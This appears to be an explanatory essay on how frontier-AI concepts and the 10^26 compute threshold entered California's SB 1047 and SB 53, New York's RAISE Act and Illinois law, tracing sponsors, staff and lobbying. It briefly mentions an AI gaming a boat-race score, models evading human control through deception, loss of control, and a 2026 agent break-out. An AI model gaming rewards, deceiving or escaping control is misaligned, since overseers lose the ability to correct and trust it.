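# How frontier catastrophic-risk concepts entered state and provincial legislation

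## The state laws and how a bill gets its wording

Frontier AI laws are state statutes that regulate companies building the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Only three US states, California, New York and Illinois, had such laws by October 2026. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study, sorts their provisions into transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers must publish an account of how they guard against catastrophe and report certain serious incidents to the state.

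The three laws share the terms "frontier model," "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident," and a cut-off of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of these, or similar ones, appeared first in the writing of AI safety researchers, a 2023 order by President Biden and the AI companies' own policies.

### Catastrophic risk, and why the states moved

AI safety writers use "catastrophic risk" for the chance that a highly capable AI system causes, or helps someone cause, harm on the scale of mass death. Some include human extinction. They worry about misuse, where a person uses a model to help develop a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack, and about loss of control, where the model acts against the wishes of the people running it.

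When California's SB 53 came up for hearing in September 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) gave legislators one example of biological risk and one of loss of control. In a classroom exercise at MIT, chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens to students within an hour and gave instructions for making them. In a boat-racing game, an AI system found that it scored more points by driving in circles, ramming other boats and catching fire than by finishing the race. The staff warned that the same gap between what a system is told to do and what people intend could be disastrous if the system had an important job.

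The staff acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely any of this is. They took the phrase "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The dilemma is that rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, while waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act. The report also covers slower harms such as job losses and market concentration, which the enacted laws leave out of "catastrophic risk."

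When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted, "especially absent federal action by Congress". No such action followed. In 2025 Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and then dropped it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. New York's Senate passed its own bill on 12 June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. Congress was still considering the moratorium at the time, as IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported.

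President Trump then tried to stop the states with a December 2025 executive order, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal funding. About a week later Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill anyway, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the de facto national rules. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the state ones. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 still found no federal framework in place.

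### The main bills

CSIS also noticed that the most demanding bills failed, while those that became law require roughly what the leading companies were already doing. California's SB 1047 is the clearest example of a demanding bill that failed. It passed the state Senate in May 2024, and Newsom vetoed it in September (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

The dates for the enacted laws come from the chaptered text of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine; *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden; and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).

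| Bill | What happened | Status in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Senate passed it 21 May 2024; Newsom vetoed it 29 September 2024 | Never became law | Foley & Lardner |
| California SB 53, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Newsom signed it 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | California Legislature, KPMG |
| New York RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | Hochul signed it 19 December 2025 and signed its amendment 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | DWT, Axios |
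| Illinois SB 315, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Governor JB Pritzker signed it 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; yearly outside audits from 2028 | Levi and colleagues |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Not close to final approval in June 2026 | Pending | CSIS |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | In early discussion in June 2026 | Pending | CSIS |

All three enacted laws determine which models they cover by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single calculation on numbers with a decimal point, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The threshold is 10^26 FLOPs. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

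The figure is a total number of operations, not a speed. The two are easy to confuse because engineers also rate chips in operations per second, which has nearly the same abbreviation. Both the California committee staff and CSIS expand FLOP as "operations per second" in their papers on these bills, but "per second" does not appear in the statute.

### How wording gets into a California bill

A California bill has an author, the legislator who introduces it. It may also have a sponsor, defined in the California State Assembly's *Glossary* as whoever developed the legislation and pushes for its passage. A sponsor can be a private group, which Capitol staff also call a "source". The official floor analysis of SB 53 (California Legislature, 2025) lists three organisations under "SOURCE": Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project. Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written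 SB 1047, introduced SB 53 as its author.

Someone other than a bill's author or source may write its final sentences. The California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process* explains that the legislator sends the idea to the Office of the Legislative Counsel, where the legislature's lawyers draft it as a bill. Amendments go through the same office. A phrase in a statute may therefore come from a research paper, an advocacy group's memo, the senator's staff, or a lawyer who wanted it to match the rest of the code.

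The bill then goes to a policy committee, and to a fiscal committee if it would cost money. Before each hearing, committee staff write a bill analysis, which explains what the bill would do and usually lists who supports and opposes it. These analyses are the best documents in the process for tracing a bill's wording, because staff often give a reason for a change. The bill goes through the same steps in the other house. If that house amends the bill, the first house has to agree to the changes.

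SB 53 shows how much can change late on. The Senate had passed it 37 to 0, and the Assembly committee had already approved it once, 10 to 0. Then came the amendments of 5 September 2025. By the staff's account they answered opponents' concerns, and among other things they

- turned "safety and security protocols" into "frontier AI frameworks",
- folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk",
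- raised the revenue line for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million,
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The committee heard the new version on 11 September, days before the end of the legislative year. Staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Some of the wording that other states later borrowed was about a week old when California's legislature finished work on the bill.

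Once both houses agree on a text, clerks proofread it and send it to the governor as the enrolled bill. The governor can sign it, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. A bill that becomes law gets a chapter number (SB 53 is chapter 138 of the statutes of 2025), and the chaptered text is the binding version. Two-thirds of each house can override a veto, but the legislature did not override the veto of SB 1047.

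Language from a vetoed bill can reappear in a later one. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, who reported in June 2025. SB 53's findings cite their report by name, and the committee staff wrote that the bill drew on SB 1047, the report and the EU's AI Act. Some parts of SB 1047 carried over whole. For example, SB 53 sets up a body to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, as SB 1047 would have.

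### New York's second round

New York has an extra step that greatly affects a bill's wording. The governor can sign a bill on the condition that the legislature later passes another bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it.

Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide from an open-government advocacy group, explains the process. The governor, the leaders of both houses, the bill's sponsors and their staffs negotiate in private. Their handshake deal is not legally binding. The governor usually outlines the changes in a signing memo, sometimes without the specifics, and the public sees the new text only when a second bill containing it is introduced. Until the governor signs that bill too, the original text is the law.

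In earlier decades, chapter amendments mostly fixed technical errors. According to a count in New York Focus's *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024), Hochul has used them on about one in seven of the bills that reached her, twice her predecessor's rate.

Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after reaching an agreement to change its text. She signed it "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and complained in her memo that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amending bill, S 8828, followed on 6 January 2026. The text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the whole article that legislators had passed in June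 and replaces it with a new one, much of it very close to California's. The June version stayed on the statute book for 98 days, from 19 December to 27 March.

Specialists have made mistakes about New York's law. In July 2026, Levi and colleagues still listed a threshold of 100 casualties and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. Both come from the repealed text; the current article has the same 50-person threshold as California and no cost test. KPMG's August 2026 alert described the amendment as still being voted on, five months after Hochul signed it. The alert also dated the signing of the RAISE Act to 16 December, but the bill's sponsor announced it on the 19th, in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025).

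### Following a term from its source to the statute

To find out what happened to a term on the way into law, one can put four things side by side:

1. what the term meant at its source, in a safety paper, the 2023 federal order or a company policy;
2. how the first bill to use it defined it;
3. the enacted text, which for New York means S 8828;
4. what officials did with it afterwards, in a rule, a reporting form or an enforcement case.

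The next step is to judge what happened to the term's meaning. It was *kept* if the law uses the term for the same thing as the source did, even if lawyers tidied the phrasing. It was *narrowed* if the idea is the same but a higher number, an extra condition or an exemption makes it cover fewer cases. It *changed in function* if the term now does a different job. For example, if a company writes a safety plan to decide when to halt its own work, and a law then adopts the plan mainly as a document to publish, the function has changed even if the contents are identical. A term can be both narrowed and changed in function, in which case a single label would leave out one of the changes.

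This comparison gives little evidence of who supplied the words. California's legislative findings state that advanced AI, without "careful diligence and reasonable precaution", could pose catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and they list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. S 8828 has the same sentence but ends it after "catastrophic risks", so New York's drafters almost certainly worked from California's text or a copy of it. The governor's staff, the sponsors, the Department of Financial Services (which will administer the law) or a company's lobbyist could have proposed borrowing the sentence or cutting its ending. The negotiations were closed, and the finished text would look the same in every case.

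Bragg and Mellins give two examples from other fields of what comparing texts would miss. New York's pesticide law gained a waiver for farmers after the state Farm Bureau objected to the original bill. A law on the ownership of shell companies lost its public database after a real estate lobby objected to its original bill. The texts alone would show both changes but not the groups' involvement, and it was reporters who connected the two.

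Two similar texts can also have a common source or influence each other. CSIS describes the companies and governments as evolving together, and the AI company Anthropic published its own model transparency framework, explicitly for legislators, while the main state bills were under discussion. If a phrase appears in both Anthropic's proposal and a bill, the dates show which was published first, but people may have seen drafts in a different order. A statement of origin, such as a "SOURCE" line, a staff analysis that names the texts a bill was modeled on, or a signing memo, is better evidence than any resemblance. Even a "SOURCE" line, though, covers the bill as a whole and not any particular sentence.

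Comparing a first bill with the enacted text also misses provisions that were added and later removed. SB 53 had no audit requirement at the start and has none now, but according to CSIS it had one for part of the summer of 2025. That intermediate version matters because Illinois later enacted a mandatory audit.

The fourth item on the list, official application, has the least material because California's law has been in force for less than a year, and those of New York and Illinois do not take effect until 1 January 2027.

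## Who brought the terms into California's bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried three bills on frontier AI between September 2023 and September 2025: SB 294, SB 1047 and SB 53. AI safety researchers, advocacy groups, legislative staff, academics chosen by the governor, AI companies and business lobbies all had some influence on the bills, but the quality of the evidence varies a lot between groups. Official statements of origin are the strongest evidence, followed by matching text, participants' own accounts, and inference from timing or motive. Participants' accounts rank below matching text because everyone involved has a reason to claim or disclaim credit.

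### SB 294 and the researchers behind it

SB 294 was an intent bill, which states what the legislature would like to do and contains no operative rules. Wiener published it in September 2023 to collect comments before writing a full bill for January.

His office set out the plan in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Companies training models above some amount of computing power would have had to give the state a written plan. The plan would cover

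- which safety risks the company was testing for,
- how it meant to improve the tests,
- what it would do if it saw warning signs of danger,
- when it would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities.

The office called this "responsible scaling", a phrase AI safety researchers used for making the growth of a company's models depend on its safety measures.

According to the press release, Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, said in the release that labs should have "clear policies for looking for early warning signs of dangerous capabilities", which is close to a summary of the plan. ARC's testing team later became METR, an organisation that evaluates models for dangerous abilities.

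A named research group was involved at the first public step, and its founder's view matches the bill's main idea. But this is Senator Wiener's own account, and being consulted doesn't mean the group drafted the bill. Wiener said he had spoken to a broad range of experts in industry and academia.

CalCompute, the public computing cluster in SB 294, built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. The law firm Akin noted in *California Senate Bill 294* that the bill did not define "frontier", so it borrowed a definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

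### The sponsors of SB 1047

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for the April hearing, names three sponsors and quotes from each one's letter.

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. In 2023 the Center organised a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its letter relied on that statement and on a warning from METR about the next generation of models.
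- Encode Justice was a youth advocacy group, now called Encode. It described the models the bill covered as "frontier AI models" and pointed to President Biden's 2023 order as a sign that the federal government took them seriously.
- Economic Security California Action wrote about market power. Its concern was that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the cloud computing that smaller AI firms need, and it defended a section of the bill requiring transparent prices.

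The letters show what each sponsor wanted from the bill, but not who drafted which clause. The pricing section is the easiest to link to a particular sponsor, and the official digest of the final bill no longer lists it.

Committee staff wrote that the bill used the same compute threshold as Biden's order. They quoted Wiener's reason for it, which was that models larger than any yet trained might have hazardous abilities. Wiener also told the committee that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers".

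The Center for AI Safety also reached legislators less directly, through staff analyses. Senate staff quoted the Center's extinction statement in their own background section, well before discussing its letter, and Assembly staff then reproduced that section in their June analysis. Members of both houses therefore read the statement as background from neutral staff, in documents that also listed the Center's lobbying arm as a sponsor.

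California's bill analyses name sponsors but not the sponsors' donors. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, publicly listed general-support grants to the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and 2023. Those grants went to the research charity, not to the Action Fund that sponsored the bill.

### What committee staff wrote themselves

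The best-documented wording in any of these bills came from the legislature's own staff. Senate Judiciary staff compared definitions of artificial intelligence from draft state privacy rules, federal law, the standards agency NIST, the OECD and the European Parliament. They then worked out a new one with Wiener and others, taking the phrase "engineered or machine-based system" from NIST. SB 53 defines an AI model with the same phrase, so both an official record and matching text support this origin, though nobody fought over the term.

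Assembly staff went much further in June. They explained in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) that the bill had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms", and they rewrote it around critical harm. Their amendments also required outside audits from 2028, created a five-member Board of Frontier Models and let a state office revise the compute threshold.

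The same analysis shows that the sponsors helped interpret the bill. At the time, the bill covered only harms that would be much harder to cause without an advanced model. Staff objected that this might exempt the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because people can commit stabbings without AI. Wiener and the sponsors told staff that they had only meant to exempt information that people could find elsewhere, such as online. Staff rewrote the text to match, and SB 53 has a similar exemption.

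Opponents also influenced this version, with mixed results for them. The bill had exempted developers from most of its requirements if they showed in advance that a model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) pointed out that this was impossible, since a company has to train a model before it can test it. Staff agreed and removed the exemption, so every developer of a covered model had to comply.

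### The opposition to SB 1047

Trade groups opposed the bill from the start, and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had already done so when Politico analysed the February text. It argued that the bill treated new models more harshly than models adapted from existing ones, and so would protect the biggest companies. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, collected statements from other critics. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) that the bill did not define the benchmarks it used to cover models below the compute threshold.

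CalChamber was well placed to argue about drafting. Its policy advocate on the bill, Ronak Daylami, had been chief consultant to the Assembly privacy committee, according to her biography in CalChamber (2024). That committee's staff rewrote the bill in June.

Wiener answered the opposition by saying that "there are people who just don't want any regulation" in the tech sector, according to Axios' *California's AI safety squeeze* (2024).

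OpenAI opposed the bill. Wiener replied on 21 August that its letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", according to a copy of his statement on Longterm Wiki. Meta, which publishes the weights of many of its models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for amendments. After Wiener amended the bill, Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain of this.

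Fortune (2024) reported on 26 August that the latest amendments took account of many of the AI industry's concerns. A comparison of the June text with the final one in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) bears this out:

- The Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen developers, had disappeared. The Board remained, inside an existing agency.
- Developers now had to take "reasonable care" against critical harm, where the June text had asked their safety plans to give "reasonable assurance".
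- A company that adapted someone else's covered model became responsible for it only if it had spent more than $10 million doing so.

The spring text required developers to certify safety under penalty of perjury. The August amendments also dropped that penalty, and the final bill required a "statement of compliance" instead.

The bill kept its main duties. A developer had to be able to shut its model down, could not release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The concessions did not win many senators over. The Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1 in May, but its final vote was 29 to 9, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*.

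### The veto

In mid-August, while the bill was still in the Assembly, eight members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had written to Governor Newsom. They called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", as Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, recalled in 2026. The article says "Newsom listened" and vetoed the bill. That may be right, but it is a journalist's inference about his motives.

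Newsom wrote in his veto message that regulating only the largest models could create a false sense of security, since "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". CalChamber's coalition had made the same argument to the Senate in April, writing that smaller models "can present much greater risks". The similarity is only weak evidence that the coalition influenced him, because many critics of compute thresholds make this argument.

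He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. But he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

Wiener said in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that the governor was complaining both that the bill went too far and that it did not go far enough. He said the governor's office could have raised these points while there was still time to change the text. He also said that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted SB 1047, but did not name them. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, blamed the influence of the "deep pocketed tech industry".

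### The governor's working group

The group that Newsom commissioned after the veto was called the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence,
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace,
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at UC Berkeley.

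Li had argued publicly against SB 1047 that August, so this was hardly a panel of the bill's friends.

Wiener tied his next bill to the working group before the group had published anything. SB 53, first printed by the California Legislature on 7 January 2025, was another statement of intent, this time to create safeguards that might include the group's findings. The group released a draft report in March and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, on 17 June. The report endorses no bill. Its slogan is "trust but verify", meaning that companies should manage their own risks but be required to show what they are doing.

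The sponsors of SB 53 then presented the bill as putting the report into law. Encode and Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 1047, while the Secure AI Project, an AI safety policy group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In their letter, which appears in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors matched four recommendations to parts of the bill, traced one numbered clause to a single sentence of the report, and attributed other items to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose.

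The sponsors quote the report on "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control", risks for which it found growing evidence. The law's findings list the same three risks and cite the report, so the list almost certainly came from there.

The table below compares the panel's advice with the final bill, using the July and September analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

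| Working group's advice | What SB 53 did with it |
|---|---|
| Make companies disclose risks and how they reduce them | Took it up, through published frameworks and transparency reports |
| Combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users | Took it up; members of the public may also report |
| Protect whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law | Took it up for some employees; a September amendment removed contractors |
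| Have independent parties evaluate safety | Audits from 2030 went in during July and came out in September |
| Keep thresholds easy to update | Weakened; a state department now advises the legislature, where the Attorney General could have changed the rules |
| Avoid thresholds based on the size of the company | Went against it, with a $500 million revenue line |

Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both quoted the report in the last row accurately. Supporters quoted it as the bill's foundation. CalChamber and two other trade groups opposed the bill and quoted the report as a reason to amend it, because the panel had warned that small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

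### How business narrowed SB 53

In July 2025 the Assembly privacy committee amended the bill to add the audits, require companies to say when a model crossed danger thresholds they had set themselves, and exempt developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue. Staff said the exemption was meant to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups.

Anthropic had published its transparency proposal for legislators earlier that month. It also suggested a revenue cut-off on the order of $100 million, and for the same reason, to spare start-ups. Staff did not credit Anthropic, and anyone might pick a round number like $100 million, but of the company's suggestions, this one most closely matches the bill.

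By September the direction had changed. In its analysis of the 5 September amendments, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), staff list more than a dozen ways in which the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". Besides the higher revenue line and lower penalties already described, the amendments

- removed the audits,
- ended the Attorney General's power to change who was covered,
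- let companies send assessments of models they use internally to the state in confidence instead of publishing them,
- excused false statements made reasonably and in good faith,
- stopped cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

Official staff's explanation of the changes to SB 53 is the strongest evidence for any outside influence on the bill, but staff do not identify which opponent asked for which change. In a joint letter, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet thanked Wiener for improvements "over the last several weeks" and asked for more. They wanted 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty, clearer limits on responsibility for models that other firms modify, and no special whistleblower rules for AI. The 5 September text, which became law, made none of these changes.

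In their letter in the floor analysis, the sponsors still praise the Attorney General's power to redefine "large developer", which the amendments had just removed. Probably nobody had updated the letter, but it suggests that the sponsors did not initiate the final cuts.

Anthropic came out for the bill at about the same time. It does not appear in the Senate's list of supporters, which staff checked on 9 September, but it does appear in the Assembly's analysis for the 11 September hearing. In its letter, Anthropic welcomed the confidential summaries that the amendments had just introduced and contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also said the bill would formalise what it and other leading companies already do. Wiener's office likewise described SB 53, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, as codifying voluntary commitments by Meta, Google,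 OpenAI and Anthropic.

Wiener and Anthropic had different reasons for making this claim. He wanted to show that the bill was moderate, and the company wanted its competitors held to rules it already followed. Their agreement makes the claim more believable.

### How good the evidence is

| Channel | What it contributed | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 order | The 10^26 threshold | Official record (Senate Judiciary Committee) |
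| Safety researchers (ARC) | Advice on SB 294, whose core was written plans for warning signs | Participants' own account |
| Sponsors | Advocacy, and an explanation of one exemption | Official record for their role; inference for most wording |
| Legislative staff | The definition of AI, and the recasting around critical harm | Official record |
| Working group | The law's list of risks, and its emphasis on transparency | Official record and matching text |
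| AI companies | Existing safety practices as a model | Participants' own account; matching text for the first revenue line |
| Trade groups and other opponents | Removal of audits and other cuts in 2025 | Official record, but not group by group |
| Members of Congress | Pressure for the 2024 veto | Inference |

The sponsors' row is the most disputed. The official record shows the sponsors were close to the drafting throughout, but it almost never links them to a particular phrase.

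### Expert advocacy or capture

Critics of the safety groups can build a case for capture from these official files alone. Wiener's office consulted ARC before any text was public. The Center for AI Safety then sponsored the bill, and staff used its statement as evidence. Nathan Calvin was the Action Fund's senior policy counsel in 2024 and is now general counsel at Encode, so some of the same people stayed involved even when the sponsors changed between the bills.

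The 38 other supporters that Senate staff listed in April 2024 included Redwood Research, the Future of Life Institute and student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT. Some of them might also have gained from the bill, because compulsory audits create work for people who know how to test dangerous models. Redwood helped METR investigate OpenAI after the agent break-out of 2026. Together with a few large donors, the supporters can look like a single group that commissioned the warnings, wrote them up and then asked the state to act on them.

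The groups' defenders would say that most bills get made this way. The front page of the public analysis names a bill's sponsor. The extinction statement was signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had little to gain from alarming regulators about their own products. Opponents had their own insiders, including a former chief consultant to the committee that rewrote the bill. Four of the eight groups that Senate staff listed against SB 53 had also been on the April 2024 list against SB 1047.

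The supporters' lists help somewhat in choosing between the two accounts. The Senate's analysis of SB 53 lists 45 supporting groups other than sponsors, and only ten of them had been on the April 2024 list. The newcomers included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU, Common Sense Media and the state Democratic Party. This evidence is limited, because the April list dates from early in the campaign and a union that signs a support letter did not necessarily help write the bill. Still, the iron workers backed both bills, and a network that needed to capture the legislature in secret would not have needed their support.

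The influence of money is harder to assess. The bill files don't cover the sponsors' donors, and a grant to a research charity is better evidence of a shared interest than of control over a clause. Mission Local reported in 2026 that Wiener's campaign for Congress had benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. That support came after both bills, so it cannot explain their wording, but it complicates any account that puts the safety groups and the companies on opposite sides.

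Some of the bill's supporters also worried about capture, in their case by industry. The Future of Life Institute warned the Senate in 2024 that private donations to CalCompute would probably come from the companies the bill regulated, and could give those companies influence over CalCompute. The legislature still let the University of California accept private donations for it.

Perhaps the better test of whether the sponsors captured the legislation is who won when the two sides disagreed. The safety groups did well at the beginning, when few others were paying attention. By 2024 their concerns about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control had become the subject of the bill, and they remain the subject of the law. Once companies and trade groups got involved, they won most of the arguments about what developers would have to do. Audits, a dedicated regulator and a ban on releasing unreasonably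 dangerous models all appeared in some version of SB 1047, but none is in the law.

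## Frontier model and the compute threshold

In AI, "frontier" models are the few that are more capable than any before them. A law needs a more exact definition so that a company can tell whether its own model is covered. All three enacted laws base theirs on the number of computing operations used in training. The term and the threshold developed separately and came together in California in 2024.

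### The 2023 definition

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the word "frontier" its regulatory meaning in July 2023. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. The paper defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could exhibit sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Its examples of such capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control through deception.

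Anderljung and colleagues took the term "foundation model" from a 2021 Stanford report by Rishi Bommasani and others, who meant a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. SB 53 uses nearly the same test, defining a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". Bommasani commented on the Anderljung paper and later helped lead the writing of California's report on frontier AI.

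"Frontier AI Regulation" used the word "could" in its definition of a frontier model so that safety rules would apply before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, since dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. It left out narrow systems, such as one that designs toxic molecules, on the view that more targeted rules would suit them better.

The paper also described its definition as too imprecise for a regulation, because a regulator would have to estimate how dangerous a model was before deciding whether the rules applied. Some co-authors preferred to define the frontier by what a developer was attempting, such as by covering any model trained with more computing power than the systems already in use.

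An appendix goes through possible legal tests. The simplest is to cover any foundation model trained with more than some number of operations, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". The authors liked several things about it. It's objective, a company can work it out before training starts, and anyone who can afford that much computing can probably afford to comply. But they saw two problems:

- Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations buys more capability every year, and models below the line become more likely to be dangerous. One fix would be a formula that lowers the threshold over time.
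- A company could openly release a model just below the line, and someone else could train it further and take the total over. The authors suggested some minimal rules for openly releasing models within one or two factors of ten of the threshold.

They also used 10^26 more modestly, as a blanket exemption. Anyone training below it would know the rules didn't apply, which would spare small and academic developers. The exemption left open whether a model above the threshold was a frontier model, but state legislators later made the threshold the only test.

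### Executive Order 14110

The compute threshold entered American policy through President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order, which uses the term "dual-use foundation models" rather than "frontier models", required companies developing such models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, security and safety test results.

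The order told the Commerce Secretary to define which models had to be reported and to keep the definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The 10^26 threshold was therefore a temporary proxy for capability. In July 2024, the law firm Foley & Lardner estimated that a training run of that size would cost roughly $100 million.

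It's unclear whether the order's drafters took the figure from the paper. The paper came out in July 2023, but its authors revised it that November, days after the order, so the current appendix doesn't prove that the paper's example came first. The drafters and the paper's authors could also have drawn on the same conversations among researchers.

The order's influence on California's bills is much clearer. SB 1047 repeats the order's slightly odd phrase "integer or floating-point operations" and its description of a large computing cluster, including the network speed of 100 gigabits per second and the capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 adopted the order's lower threshold for biological models.

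President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Eight months later, Governor Newsom signed a California law that used the same compute threshold.

### SB 1047's changing definition

SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title, but its rules applied to "covered models". In the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text that Senator Wiener introduced that February, there were three ways for a model to be covered:

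1. Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.
2. People could reasonably expect it to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.
3. It fell short on a particular benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability".

The second and third routes accounted for improvements in algorithms. If a company achieved the same capability with a tenth of the compute, its model would still be covered. But developers would have had to guess at the comparison, because no publicly known model had passed 10^26 operations when Wiener introduced the bill.

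By the April hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the test had become similar performance "as assessed by commonly used benchmarks". *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, by the policy-tracking firm MultiState, explains that critics still objected because they expected many models to pass 10^26 soon and feared that the performance clause would catch smaller models that were worse on every benchmark but roughly as capable in general.

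Wiener responded by dropping the performance clause, which had covered models below the compute threshold if they matched the capability of one above it. He also added a condition that the computing had to cost more than $100 million, so a model now had to pass both thresholds to be covered. "We're not looking to cover startups", he said, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the changes severely weakened the bill, as he wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*.

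The cost threshold also made the bill's coverage depend on the price of training. If one company spent $150 million on a training run of 1.5 x 10^26 operations, and another repeated the run two years later for $75 million because prices had halved, the second model would fall outside SB 1047 despite being just as capable as the first.

### The fine-tuning tier

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. The final text, archived as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 x 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The June version had only the operations threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

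If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 x 10^25 cost $30 million. The $10 million condition would therefore have made no difference until prices fell by two-thirds.

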